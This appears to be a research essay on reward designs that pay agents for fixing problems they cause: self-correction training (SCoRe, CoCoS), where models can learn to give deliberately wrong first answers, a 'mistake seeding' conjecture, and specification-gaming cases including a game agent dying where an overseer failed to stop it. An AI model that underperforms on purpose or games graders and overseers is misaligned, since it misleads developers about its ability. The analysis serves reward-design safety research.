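Curt replies now seem to work better with both angry and calm customers. Customers who get angry only at a curt reply are easier to settle with than those who get angry regardless, so adding them to the angry group improves that group's results. They are harder to settle with than customers who always stay calm, so removing them from the calm group improves its results too. Random assignment does not prevent this error, because the analyst introduces it afterwards by sorting customers by mood.

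If the company turns this analysis into a score, the error will reward employees for being curt, as well as mislead whoever reads the results. Suppose the company bases its expectations on the helpful group's settlement rates, 85% for calm customers and 30% for angry ones. An employee who gives 100 of these customers a curt reply ends up with 40 calm and 60 angry, so the company expects 52 settlements. The employee achieves 66, for an average residual of +0.14, while a helpful employee averages 0.

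The usual advice to researchers is to adjust only for variables measured before the treatment, which here means using pre-decision difficulty. All the customers arrived calm, so under this rule the company would expect 74 settlements from either group, and the curt employee would score −0.08.

Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a path can still be the right choice. In a well-known case, Berkeley admitted a higher share of men than of women, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Department choice therefore lies on the path from gender to admission. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper describes Judea Pearl's argument that the university was not discriminating, because the difference arose from that choice. His argument assumes that the university used department choice only to fit the right number of students into each department. The paper contrasts this with a university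 that lowers admission rates in departments popular with women to admit fewer women. Adjusting for department would hide that discrimination. Whether the adjustment is fair depends partly on who is responsible for the variable being adjusted for, and a dispute agent that provokes a customer is responsible for the customer's anger.

### Wrong diagrams and repeated decisions

The graphical test is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know the causal relationships because these follow from how they designed the agent and its objective. The company knows how its formula turns recorded difficulty into a score, but it has to find out whether curt replies anger customers and whether the agent can alter a file. Omitting an arrow is more dangerous than adding an unnecessary one, which only causes a false alarm, because the test can then rule out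 an incentive that exists. Relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a causal diagram.

Two people can also draw the same system differently. Carey credits Paul Christiano with the example of a program that uses Q-learning, which means it estimates how much reward each available action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is treated as the agent and the reward as its utility, the program has an instrumental control incentive on the situation its action leads to. If only the component that picks the action is treated as the agent, with the estimate as its utility, the resulting situation is a side effect and the incentive disappears from the diagram, although the program behaves exactly as before. A dispute agent of this kind would keep provoking customers as long as it estimated a higher reward for curt replies.

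The 2021 criterion also covers only a single decision, whereas a dispute agent writes several replies. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply it to several decisions. One treats the agent's policy for the whole conversation as a single decision, but then the analysis no longer shows which reply the incentive belongs to. The other examines one reply at a time and holds the policy for the others fixed, which can be unrealistic because the agent might change those replies too. They suggest that the single-decision criterion is suitable when nothing else adapts to the change being considered, so it could be unsuitable for a company that keeps re-estimating its expected outcomes from new cases.

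Carey has extended the definition to several decisions. His example is a lock that opens with the code 9-9, where the agent chooses each digit separately. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if it starts with a 9, but not if it starts with an 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever comes next. Carey therefore distinguishes between incentives that exist under every policy for the other decisions, those that exist under every optimal policy, and those that exist only under some policy.

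The dispute agent's incentive to provoke customers also depends on what it does later. If it always hands the customer to a human in the end, and the company leaves such cases out of its score, a curt first reply doesn't raise its score. Provoking customers helps its score only when it can settle disputes with angry customers. Early in training, an agent may therefore have no incentive to provoke customers, but gain one as it improves.

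Carey also proves that the single-decision test can still rule out incentives. The test treats every decision but one as a chance node. If no directed path then runs from the remaining decision through the variable to the utility, no policy for the other decisions can give that decision an instrumental control incentive on the variable. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a more complete result for information. It covers several decisions, provided the agent remembers enough of what came before, but it identifies only the variables an agent could benefit from knowing, not those it could benefit from influencing.

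In a conversation with several replies, the customer's mood before the second reply is also his mood after the first. If the company updates the difficulty rating before each reply, a path therefore runs from the first reply through the updated rating and the expected outcome to the score. To avoid this, the company has to fix the rating before the conversation begins. Even that may be too late for a customer who comes back with another complaint, because the same agent may have annoyed him last time. A gain score always has a path of this kind when the baseline is the agent's own earlier result.

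## Rewards for self-correction and deliberately wrong first answers

Some methods for training language models to correct their own mistakes have the model answer a question, review its answer and answer again. Part of the reward is a gain score, which measures how much the second answer improves on the first. A model that could have answered correctly the first time may therefore earn more by giving a wrong answer and then fixing it.

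### Two attempts at one question

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early method of this kind. The model writes a solution to a problem, then gets an instruction to rewrite it because it might contain an error. The instruction is the same whether or not the solution was right, so the model has to judge that for itself. During training, a program checks both answers and gives the first a reward *r₁* and the second a reward *r₂*, each equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

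Models were bad at self-correction before they were trained for it. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of the problems right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

Kumar and colleagues first tried rewarding the model for a correct second answer. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, because the model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this strategy can earn as much reward as real self-correction. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus for improvement.

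### The SCoRe bonus

SCoRe trains the model in two stages. In stage one, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the untrained model would have written. In stage two, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of *α(r₂ − r₁)*, with *α* set to 10. Added up over both attempts, the stage-two reward is:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

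| First answer | Second answer | *r₁ + r₂* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is sure of the solution would get a total of 2 for giving it twice and 11 for giving a wrong answer first and then the solution. The wrong first answer leads to a higher total whenever *α* is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend.

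A model that is less sure has to consider how a wrong first answer affects its chances at the second attempt. Let *p* be its chance of a right second answer after a right first one, and *q* its chance after a wrong first one. A wrong first answer gives the higher total if:

$$p - q < \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1}$$

When *α* is 10, the right-hand side is 0.82, so a wrong first answer gives a higher expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a right second answer by more than 82 percentage points.

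The trained models come close to that limit on mathematics. On MATH, the SCoRe model keeps 97.7% of its right answers and repairs 14.5% of its wrong ones, so the average reward is 1.74 after a right first answer and 1.60 after a wrong one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, a model trained with SCoRe keeps 94.3% and repairs 31.9%, so the averages are 1.37 and 3.51. These figures understate the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the problems a model gets wrong by accident are mostly the hard ones, and a mistake it plants in a problem it can solve should be much easier to repair.

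### Which answer gets credit for the bonus

A model learns to plant mistakes only if training credits the correction bonus to the first answer. A trajectory reward does this because it applies to every action in the episode. If an episode earns 11, training makes both the wrong first answer and the correction more likely. A per-turn reward affects only the turn that earns it, so a correction bonus changes how the model corrects but has no direct effect on its first answer.

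SCoRe rewards each turn separately. Kumar and colleagues state in an appendix that all their experiments used only the instantaneous reward. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor *γ*, the share of a later reward that counts towards an earlier action, to zero. The first answer's update therefore includes *r₁* but not the bonus, so a right first answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

This detail matters a great deal, because the objective that Kumar and colleagues write down for stage two adds up the rewards from both attempts. A developer who implemented that sum as a trajectory reward would pay the model to get its first answer wrong. With a discount factor between 0 and 1, the credit for the first answer would be:

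$$r_1 + \gamma\,[\,r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\,] = (1 - \gamma\alpha)\,r_1 + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

If the model gets the second answer right either way, a wrong first answer earns a higher total reward when *γα* is above 1. Kumar and colleagues tried a discount factor of 0.8, but with *α* at 1, which gives 1.8 for two right answers and 1.6 for a correction. The model again learned to keep its first answers unchanged. With *α* at 10, the same discount factor would have given 1.8 for two right answers and 8.8 for a correction, so their experiment did not test whether a model would learn to make mistakes on purpose.

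Per-turn rewards also change how the bonus affects the second answer. The first answer is fixed by then. If it was wrong, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. If it was right, a right second answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, so subtracting 10*r₁* does not, on average, change what the model learns. In effect, the bonus makes the second answer count eleven times as much as it otherwise would, relative to the first answer and the penalty for drifting.

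### The penalty for drifting

The penalty for drifting from the untrained model can also discourage planted mistakes. It equals a coefficient *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the untrained model's. Suppose that a wrong first answer earns *g* more than a right one. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty then multiplies the odds of a wrong first answer by:

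$$e^{g/\beta}$$

A large enough coefficient keeps this factor close to 1. But SCoRe's coefficient in stage two is only 0.01, and under a trajectory reward *g* would be 9 for a model that can always repair its mistake. The factor would then be *e*⁹⁰⁰, so the penalty would have practically no effect. The coefficient would have to be about 13 to keep the odds from more than doubling. Stage one has a stricter penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, but that is also far too small, and it applies before the bonus exists. Its purpose was to stop the model from treating the two attempts as one. The per-turn reward provides almost all of SCoRe's protection against planted mistakes.

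In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also trained the model to correct first answers that the untrained model had written. The model being trained has no influence on those answers, so it cannot lower the baseline.

### First answers under SCoRe

If the SCoRe models had learned to plant mistakes, their first answers should have got worse. Kumar and colleagues report these results, with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval:

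| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| MATH, SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% |

On MATH, first answers improved by 7.4 points and were equally accurate with and without the bonus, which raised only the accuracy of second answers. On HumanEval, first answers fell by 1.3 points, or two problems out of 164, while second answers solved 13 more problems than before. Even if both lost problems were deliberate mistakes, they could not account for the 13-problem gain. These results fit a training procedure that never credits the bonus to the first answer.

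### CoCoS and the discount factor

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn that a model rewarded for the difference *r₂ − r₁* may deliberately make its first answer worse. They interpret SCoRe's strict penalty on the first answer as a defence against this, although Kumar and colleagues introduced it for a different reason.

That penalty did not work on small models. When Cho and colleagues applied SCoRe's first stage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They suggest this happened because the model revises so little. Among its wrong second answers, 93% were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini. A penalty that keeps the first answer from changing then keeps the second from changing too. Removing the penalty prevented the collapse in Qwen but not in Llama-3.2-1B.

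Their own method, CoCoS, drops the strict penalty and changes the reward:

$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma r_1 = r_2 - (1-\gamma)\,r_1$$

Here *γ* is a weight on the first answer, although Cho and colleagues also call it a discount factor. They set it to 0.5, which gives *r₂ − 0.5r₁*. Two right answers earn 0.5, while a wrong answer followed by a right one still earns twice as much, 1. CoCoS also uses a trajectory reward. The update multiplies the probability changes for both answers by the same total, so the first answer does get credit for the later improvement.

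Cho and colleagues compared four values of *γ*:

| *γ* | Reward | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *r₂ − r₁* | 0 | 1 | The model often lowered *r₁* |
| 0.5 | *r₂ − 0.5r₁* | 0.5 | 1 | Both answers improved |
| 1 | *r₂* | 1 | 1 | The model did not learn to correct itself |
| 2 | *r₁ + r₂* | 2 | 1 | Training became unstable |

The only setting that gives a higher reward for answering correctly twice is the unstable one. The result for *γ* = 0 is direct evidence that a language model can learn to do worse at first when a trajectory reward favors improvement. Cho and colleagues call this deliberate, based on learning curves that show the first answer's reward falling. The curves don't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

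At *γ* = 0.5 the incentive seems to survive, yet first answers mostly improved. The starting models in this table are the ones Cho and colleagues had prepared for training:

| Test and model | Start, first answer | CoCoS, first answer | CoCoS, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen | 9.0% | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| MBPP, Llama | 10.4% | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| MBPP, DeepSeek | 16.6% | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 24.4% | 29.3% | 32.3% |
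| HumanEval, Llama | 15.2% | 34.1% | 39.6% |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.0% |
| ODEX, Qwen | 21.2% | 23.0% | 28.9% |
| ODEX, Llama | 13.2% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| ODEX, DeepSeek | 27.3% | 26.2% | 31.4% |

MBPP and ODEX are also sets of Python problems, and all the training problems came from MBPP. Some of the improvement on MBPP only made up for earlier losses, because preparing the models for training had badly hurt their performance there. Before that preparation, with three worked examples in the prompt, Qwen already solved 43.8% of the problems at the first attempt and DeepSeek 46.4%. Llama solved only 27.6%, so its rise to 57.2% is a real gain.

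The models' correction rates can explain why a *γ* of 0.5 worked and 0 did not. A right first answer earns *p − (1 − γ)* on average, and a wrong one earns *q*. After training, Qwen keeps 96% of its right answers on MBPP (*p*) and repairs 20% of its wrong ones (*q*). With *γ* at 0.5, a right first answer is worth 0.46, more than the 0.20 for a wrong one. With *γ* at 0, it is worth only −0.04, while a wrong one still earns 0.20. These values are approximate because CoCoS gives partial credit for each unit test a program passes, but the gap is wide in both cases.

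On this account, CoCoS is safe only while its models are bad at correcting themselves. If Qwen could fix more than 46% of its wrong answers, starting with a wrong answer would increase its reward at *γ* = 0.5 as well. A larger model might reach that rate, or a small one might learn to make mistakes it could easily fix. Cho and colleagues trained only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

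### Telling a planted mistake from an ordinary one

One correction that Cho and colleagues present shows how harmless a planted mistake could look. The task was to write a function that detects duplicates in a list, and the tests in the prompt called it `test_duplicate`. The model's first program had the right logic but named the function `contains_duplicate`, so every test failed. Its second program changed the name and passed. Cho and colleagues treat this as an ordinary naming error, and it probably was. But the same error would be almost ideal for a model that planted mistakes it could easily correct, and nobody could tell from this one transcript whether the error was deliberate.

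Average accuracy is more informative, but it can fall for reasons other than planted mistakes. Cho and colleagues also trained a comparison model, Turn-RL, only to correct first answers that they had collected in advance, so its own first attempts could not affect its reward. Even so, the Qwen version's first-attempt accuracy on ODEX was 10.9%, about half the starting model's 21.2%. Both attempts use the same network, so training it to correct programs can damage its ability to write them. A drop in first-attempt accuracy is therefore a reason to look for planted mistakes, but not proof of them.

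A better test would compare a trajectory reward with a per-turn reward while keeping everything else the same. If only the trajectory reward lowered first-attempt accuracy, the drop could not be a side effect of learning to correct. It would also help to give each model the same questions without a second attempt, to see whether it then solves problems that it first gets wrong when a second attempt follows.

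### Paying for the right first answer

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing the exploit in their own codebase. They give no figures, so their report is weaker evidence than the CoCoS learning curves. Their method, Self-Disagreement, trains a model to decide whether to stand by an answer when someone disputes it.

The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its own answer. It returns to the original conversation, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and gives a final answer. The training procedure never rewards the opposing argument, but it treats the first and final answers as one trajectory, so the first answer gets credit for everything that follows.

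Most of the reward comes from four terms:

- 1 for a right first answer
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if both the first answer and the opposing answer were wrong
- 0.4 for judging the opposing answer correctly
- −0.5 for abandoning a right answer, or for rejecting a right opposing answer and staying wrong

If the model always judges the opposing answer correctly and its output is readable, the totals are:

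| First answer | Opposing answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.1 |

Without the credit for a right first answer, the doubled reward for finding the answer unaided would encourage deliberate mistakes, because an agent would earn 1.4 for being right throughout and 2.4 for recovering from a wrong first answer. The credit makes up the difference, so recovering can earn as much as a right first answer but never more.

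In practice the model would usually do worse than that. It gets the doubled reward only if the opposing answer is also wrong, and over 256,000 training exchanges, the opposing answer was right 38% of the time when the first answer was wrong. A model that planted a mistake and then made every later decision perfectly would average about 2.02, compared with 2.4 for a right first answer. If the model knows the solution, it would probably correct the planted mistake in its opposing answer more than 38% of the time, which would bring the average closer to 1.4.

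Abbasloo and Cheng also chose their training questions by pre-decision difficulty. Before training the model, they sampled 32 of its answers to each question and kept the 476 of 2,629 questions that it got right more than 5% and at most 60% of the time. Because difficulty is measured before training, the model cannot make a question count as harder during training. The questions are also hard enough to produce plenty of genuine mistakes for the model to learn from.

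### First answers under Self-Disagreement

Abbasloo and Cheng check that first-answer accuracy is no lower than with other training methods at the same step. They call this only a control, because training raised first-answer accuracy under every method. This caution is sensible, since a model could get better at a subject while deliberately making some mistakes, and its average might still go up.

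Their comparison with a model trained only to answer correctly, with no later exchange, is more convincing. Such a model has no reason to plant anything. These are averages over nine public tests, in which each model faced its own opposing argument:

| | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained on a single answer | 54.1% | 50.1% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% |
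| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| Trained on a single answer | 37.0% | 23.1% |
| SCoRe | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 36.9% | 37.8% |

The first answers of the Self-Disagreement models are at least as good as those of the single-answer models on Qwen, and within a tenth of a point on Gemma. If the models had learned to make deliberate mistakes on more than a small share of questions, their first answers should have scored noticeably lower. The prompt for the first answer is the same in training and testing, so a habit of making such mistakes would probably have carried over to testing.

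Abbasloo and Cheng also tested other rewards, one of which does favor planted mistakes. It halves the credit for a right first answer and adds 0.3 when the model corrects itself unaided. A wrong answer followed by an unaided correction then earns 2.7, compared with 1.9 for two right answers. Even after allowing for the times when the opposing answer is right, a model that planted a mistake and then decided perfectly would average about 2.2. Yet first-answer accuracy was 70.6% under this reward and 71.0% under the full reward, a difference of one question out of 327, with one training run each.

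The incentive existed, but there is no sign that the model learned to follow it, and it may never have had the chance. When the first answer and the opposing answer are both wrong, even the fully trained Qwen model ends up with the right answer only 4.3% of the time, so its unintentional mistakes almost never earn the large reward. To learn the strategy, the model would have to happen to make the unusual kind of mistake that it can correct but its opposing argument does not.

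### The SCoRe comparison

Abbasloo and Cheng's comparison is also an independent test of SCoRe, again with *α* at 10. On Qwen, SCoRe's first answers are almost as good as Self-Disagreement's. On Gemma, they are about four points worse than those of the other trained models and vary much more between training runs.

Planted mistakes are an unlikely explanation for the Gemma result. Abbasloo and Cheng describe the SCoRe rewards as per turn, with no discounting across turns. If the bonus had counted towards the first answer undiscounted, the model would have lost 9 points for each right first answer, and accuracy on Qwen would hardly have risen. The Gemma result has simpler explanations. SCoRe spent 50 of its 100 training steps in stage one, which does not reward first answers. About 5% of its first answers during training were also unreadable, compared with less than 2% for the other methods,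 and unreadable answers count as wrong.

SCoRe did much less to help models keep right answers under challenge. In a separate test on Qwen, the untrained model abandoned a right answer on 10.3% of all questions, the SCoRe model on 12.2% and the Self-Disagreement model on 1.0%. The test gave Self-Disagreement an advantage because every model had to judge an opposing argument, which SCoRe does not train. It is weak evidence of which method is better at SCoRe's own task of finding errors without an outside argument.

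The gains from Self-Disagreement could also have come from copying, since a model that simply adopted the opposing answer would appear to correct itself whenever that answer was right. Abbasloo and Cheng found that the final answer matched the opposing one 69.3% of the time when they rewarded only the first answer, and 39.3% to 41.9% of the time when they also rewarded correct verdicts. Models that did better under challenge copied less.

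### Choosing between checkpoints

Per-turn rewards prevent the bonus from rewarding the first answer during a training run. But developers also choose between finished models, settings and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). If they choose by gain score, they can favour models with worse first answers, even though no training update rewarded a wrong first answer.

Kumar and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus and covered both attempts, each point of first-attempt accuracy lowered a checkpoint's score by 0.09 and each point of second-attempt accuracy raised it by 0.11. A checkpoint with SCoRe's final MATH accuracies, 60.0% and 64.4%, would score 1.68. One with 55% and 61% would score 1.76 and be chosen instead, although it is less accurate on both attempts. The effect is weak because a single run offers few checkpoints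 and they differ mostly by chance, but it favors lower first-attempt accuracy. Choosing by second-attempt accuracy would avoid this.

Researchers create the same problem when they rank methods by the improvement between attempts. With the DeepSeek model on MBPP, CoCoS scores higher than Turn-RL on both the first attempt (48.2% against 36.4%) and the second (60.4% against 55.4%), but it improves by only 12.2 points, while Turn-RL improves by 19.0. A field that rewarded the larger improvement would gradually select for poor first answers, even if no one intended this and no model had learned to plant mistakes.

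### Outer loops that restore an incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an outer loop can bring back an incentive that the training itself hides. They studied learning systems that change the data they later receive. A recommender does this when its choices alter what users like or drive some of them away.

Krueger and colleagues' basic test resembles a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its future self. At every step, one action gives more reward now but worsens the next step, and the other gives less reward now but improves the next step. An agent with a discount factor of zero should always take the reward now. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Some learners began to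 sacrifice immediate reward. No individual update favoured this, but learners that did it accumulated more reward and were more likely to survive selection.

Q-learning also failed the test in some cases without an outer loop. This can happen when a learner tends to repeat its actions, because it then encounters good conditions mostly after acting generously. It may then credit its current generous action with the results of the previous one.

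Context swapping, the proposed remedy, regularly moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice then improves conditions for another learner, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. The method worked in its original tests, which used small artificial environments and no language models.

### The mistake-seeding conjecture

Mistake seeding is the conjecture that something similar could happen to chat models. Developers often reward a chat model only for its latest message, so rewarding a correction doesn't directly reward the message that contained the mistake. But the earlier messages may come from the same model or a previous version of it. Over several rounds of training, a habit of making small mistakes could supply later rounds with easy corrections. An agent that uses tools could do the same with errors it knows how to recover from. The experiments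 described here don't show that any chat model has learned this.

A simple example shows what the conjecture requires. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a good message, deducts 0.2 for a small mistake and adds 0.5 for correcting a mistake in the previous message. The figures are invented:

| Habit | Previous message was clean | Previous message had a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes, corrects any it finds | 1.0 | 1.5 |
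| Plants a small mistake, corrects any it finds | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The careful model scores 0.2 more in any given conversation, so training that compares different replies to the same conversation will favour careful replies, however many mistakes the history contains.

The result changes if each model continues only its own conversations and developers then select between models. The seeding model finds a mistake to correct every time and averages 1.3, while the careful model never finds one and averages 1.0, so developers keep the seeding model. Context swapping would remove this advantage. If both models continued a shared pool of conversations, the careful model would gain just as much from the planted mistakes and would keep its lead of 0.2.

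In a shared pool, seeding can spread only if the replies that correct mistakes are also the ones that make them. If careful replies never corrected anything, they would score 1.0 in every conversation, and seeding replies would outscore them once more than 40% of the previous messages contained a mistake. Below that level seeding would die out, so something else would have to make it common first. The two habits would also have to stay linked over many rounds, even though a reply that corrected mistakes without making any would outscore both careful and seeding replies.

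The conjecture also assumes that graders score a correction higher than a message that was right all along. In the example, a correction that adds less than 0.2 would not make up for the score lost to the planted mistake, even for a model that continues only its own conversations. Developers can measure this by showing graders the same final answer after a history with a mistake and after one without. They could test the rest of the conjecture by training one group of models on their own earlier messages and another on messages from unrelated models, then counting easily corrected mistakes in both groups.

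## Agents that create the problems they are rewarded for solving

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional office-cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up. Such a robot may create work for itself to earn more, though the paper reports no experiment with one. A chat model that planted errors for itself to correct would be behaving similarly.

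### The cleaning robot

Suppose the robot earns one point per mess cleaned, and needs one step to make a mess and one step to clean it. In an office with ten messes, an honest robot earns ten points and stops. A robot that keeps knocking over a cup and mopping up earns a point every two steps for as long as it runs. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99 per step, the endless cycle is still worth about 50 points:

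$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50$$

Adjusting for difficulty makes this worse. If an ink stain earns five points and spilled coffee earns one, the robot does better with ink as long as it can clean up the stain in fewer than nine steps.

Amodei and colleagues suggest capping rewards in some cases, and say the cap may have to apply to the total instead of each step. A cap would limit the robot's mess-making without ending it. If the office produces an average of six messes a day and the robot is rewarded for cleaning up to ten, it can earn more reward by making four of its own. Lowering the cap to six removes that incentive on an average day, but on a day with only three messes the robot would make three more.

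The office could reward the robot for a clean room instead of for cleaning. The robot then gains nothing by making messes, but it may cover them up or disable its vision so that it finds none.

### Agents that undo their own progress

Some trained agents have done something close to this. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the half of each circle where it approached the goal, and rode away without penalty on the other half.

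Suppose the reward had been one point per metre of approach and the goal had been a kilometre away. A straight ride would earn 1,000 points. A circle with a radius of 50 metres brings the bicycle 100 metres closer on every lap before taking it away again, so ten laps would also earn 1,000 points, and the agent could keep circling for more. Randløv and Alstrøm also point out that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle. This stability may have helped the agent discover circling.

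A Lego Mindstorms robot did much the same in 2004. Its designers rewarded it for staying on a marked path and let it go only forward, left or right, so they expected it to follow the path to the end. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards and drive over the first straight stretch again and again. They had to add a reward for moving forward.

Programs that learn the video game Road Runner tend to get themselves killed near the end of the first level so they can repeat it. Losing a life is a real setback, but the programs earn their points by replaying the level, not by recovering. In 2017, researchers tried to block these deaths with an overseer, a neural network trained on human examples. The program learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the overseer sometimes failed to stop it.

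OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The trained agent's boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

The CoastRunners boat exploits targets that reappear on their own, so rewarding it only once for each target would stop it. The cleaning robot makes new messes to clean up, and it could keep doing so even if it were rewarded only once per mess.

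Giving each reward only once can prevent endless loops but still leave a small incentive for detours. The agent in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) moves between panoramas, images taken at points across a city. It earns early rewards within 200 metres of the goal, and a panorama 150 metres away earns half as much as the goal itself. To stop the agent from circling the goal to collect these rewards, the designers rewarded each panorama only once, and only if the agent was getting closer to the goal. They acknowledge that a longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one. The reported results count only the rewards for reaching the goal, so detours cannot inflate them.

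None of these agents damaged something and then earned a reward for repairing it. There seems to be no documented case of a simulated agent doing so, whether in robotics, traffic control or network defence.

### Charging for the mess

Rewards for partial progress are called reward shaping, and they help an agent learn faster than it would from the final result alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can safely add. The designer gives every state *s* of the environment a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For each move from *s* to *s′*, the agent then receives an extra:

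$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that adding reward through potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best. Any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

For the cleaning robot, let the potential be minus the number of messes. Making a mess in a clean office lowers the potential from 0 to −1, so the robot receives *γ* × (−1) − 0 = −*γ*. Cleaning it up brings *γ* × 0 − (−1) = 1. That reward comes one step later, so from the robot's starting point it is worth *γ*, and the two cancel:

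| | Making the mess | Cleaning it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per mess cleaned, no discounting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay per mess cleaned, *γ* = 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Potential-based, no discounting | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Potential-based, *γ* = 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

If ten other messes are lying around, the discounted sum for making and cleaning an eleventh is 0.199 points rather than zero. The robot still gains nothing by making the mess, because it would receive the same 0.199 points for standing still for two steps. It receives these points because discounting makes a negative potential count for slightly less at each step.

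This works because almost everything cancels when the shaping rewards are added up. Over *T* steps, the total is:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The total from such rewards depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps. An agent that rides a bicycle back to its starting point earns no more from them than one that stays there.

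The same equation shows that potential-based rewards cannot replace a main reward. With discounting, the first term shrinks towards zero as the robot keeps running, so the total approaches −Φ(*s₀*). In an office with ten messes, that is 10 points whether the robot cleans them all or never moves. The robot therefore needs another reason to clean, such as a reward for every hour the office is clean.

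Potential-based shaping also cannot repair a bad main reward, because it preserves the best policy even when that policy is harmful. If the office still awards a point for each mess cleaned and adds potential-based rewards on top, making messes remains the best policy. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners as shaping that was not potential-based. Replacing them with potential-based rewards would stop the boat from gaining reward by circling, but the designers would also have to reward it for finishing the race.

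The safe form seems to have few practical drawbacks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. Learning was only marginally faster, but the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale and therefore easier to tune.

A score that adjusts for difficulty has to deduct as many points for creating a difficulty as it adds for handling one. If cleaning up ink earns five points, spilling it must lose five, and turning a coffee stain into an ink stain must lose four. The dispute agent gets a 40-point allowance when a customer turns angry. If the company also deducted 40 points for the change in mood, provoking a calm customer would lower the agent's residual from +0.02 to −0.15 instead of raising it to +0.25. The company would need to know the customer's earlier mood, and the deduction would also penalize agents whose customers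 lost their temper for other reasons.

### Models that write their own problems

Some training methods reward a model, the setter, for writing problems that challenge a solver. The designers want this manufactured difficulty because a solver learns little from problems it always or never gets right. The setter would be reward hacking if it found problems that counted as difficult but taught the solver nothing.

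In R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, the solver answers each question several times. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the setter's reward as:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|$$

Here *p* is the probability of the solver's most common answer. The setter earns 1 if that answer comes up half the time and 0 if it comes up every time. The setter and solver have separate weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), the two train in turns, each frozen while the other learns.

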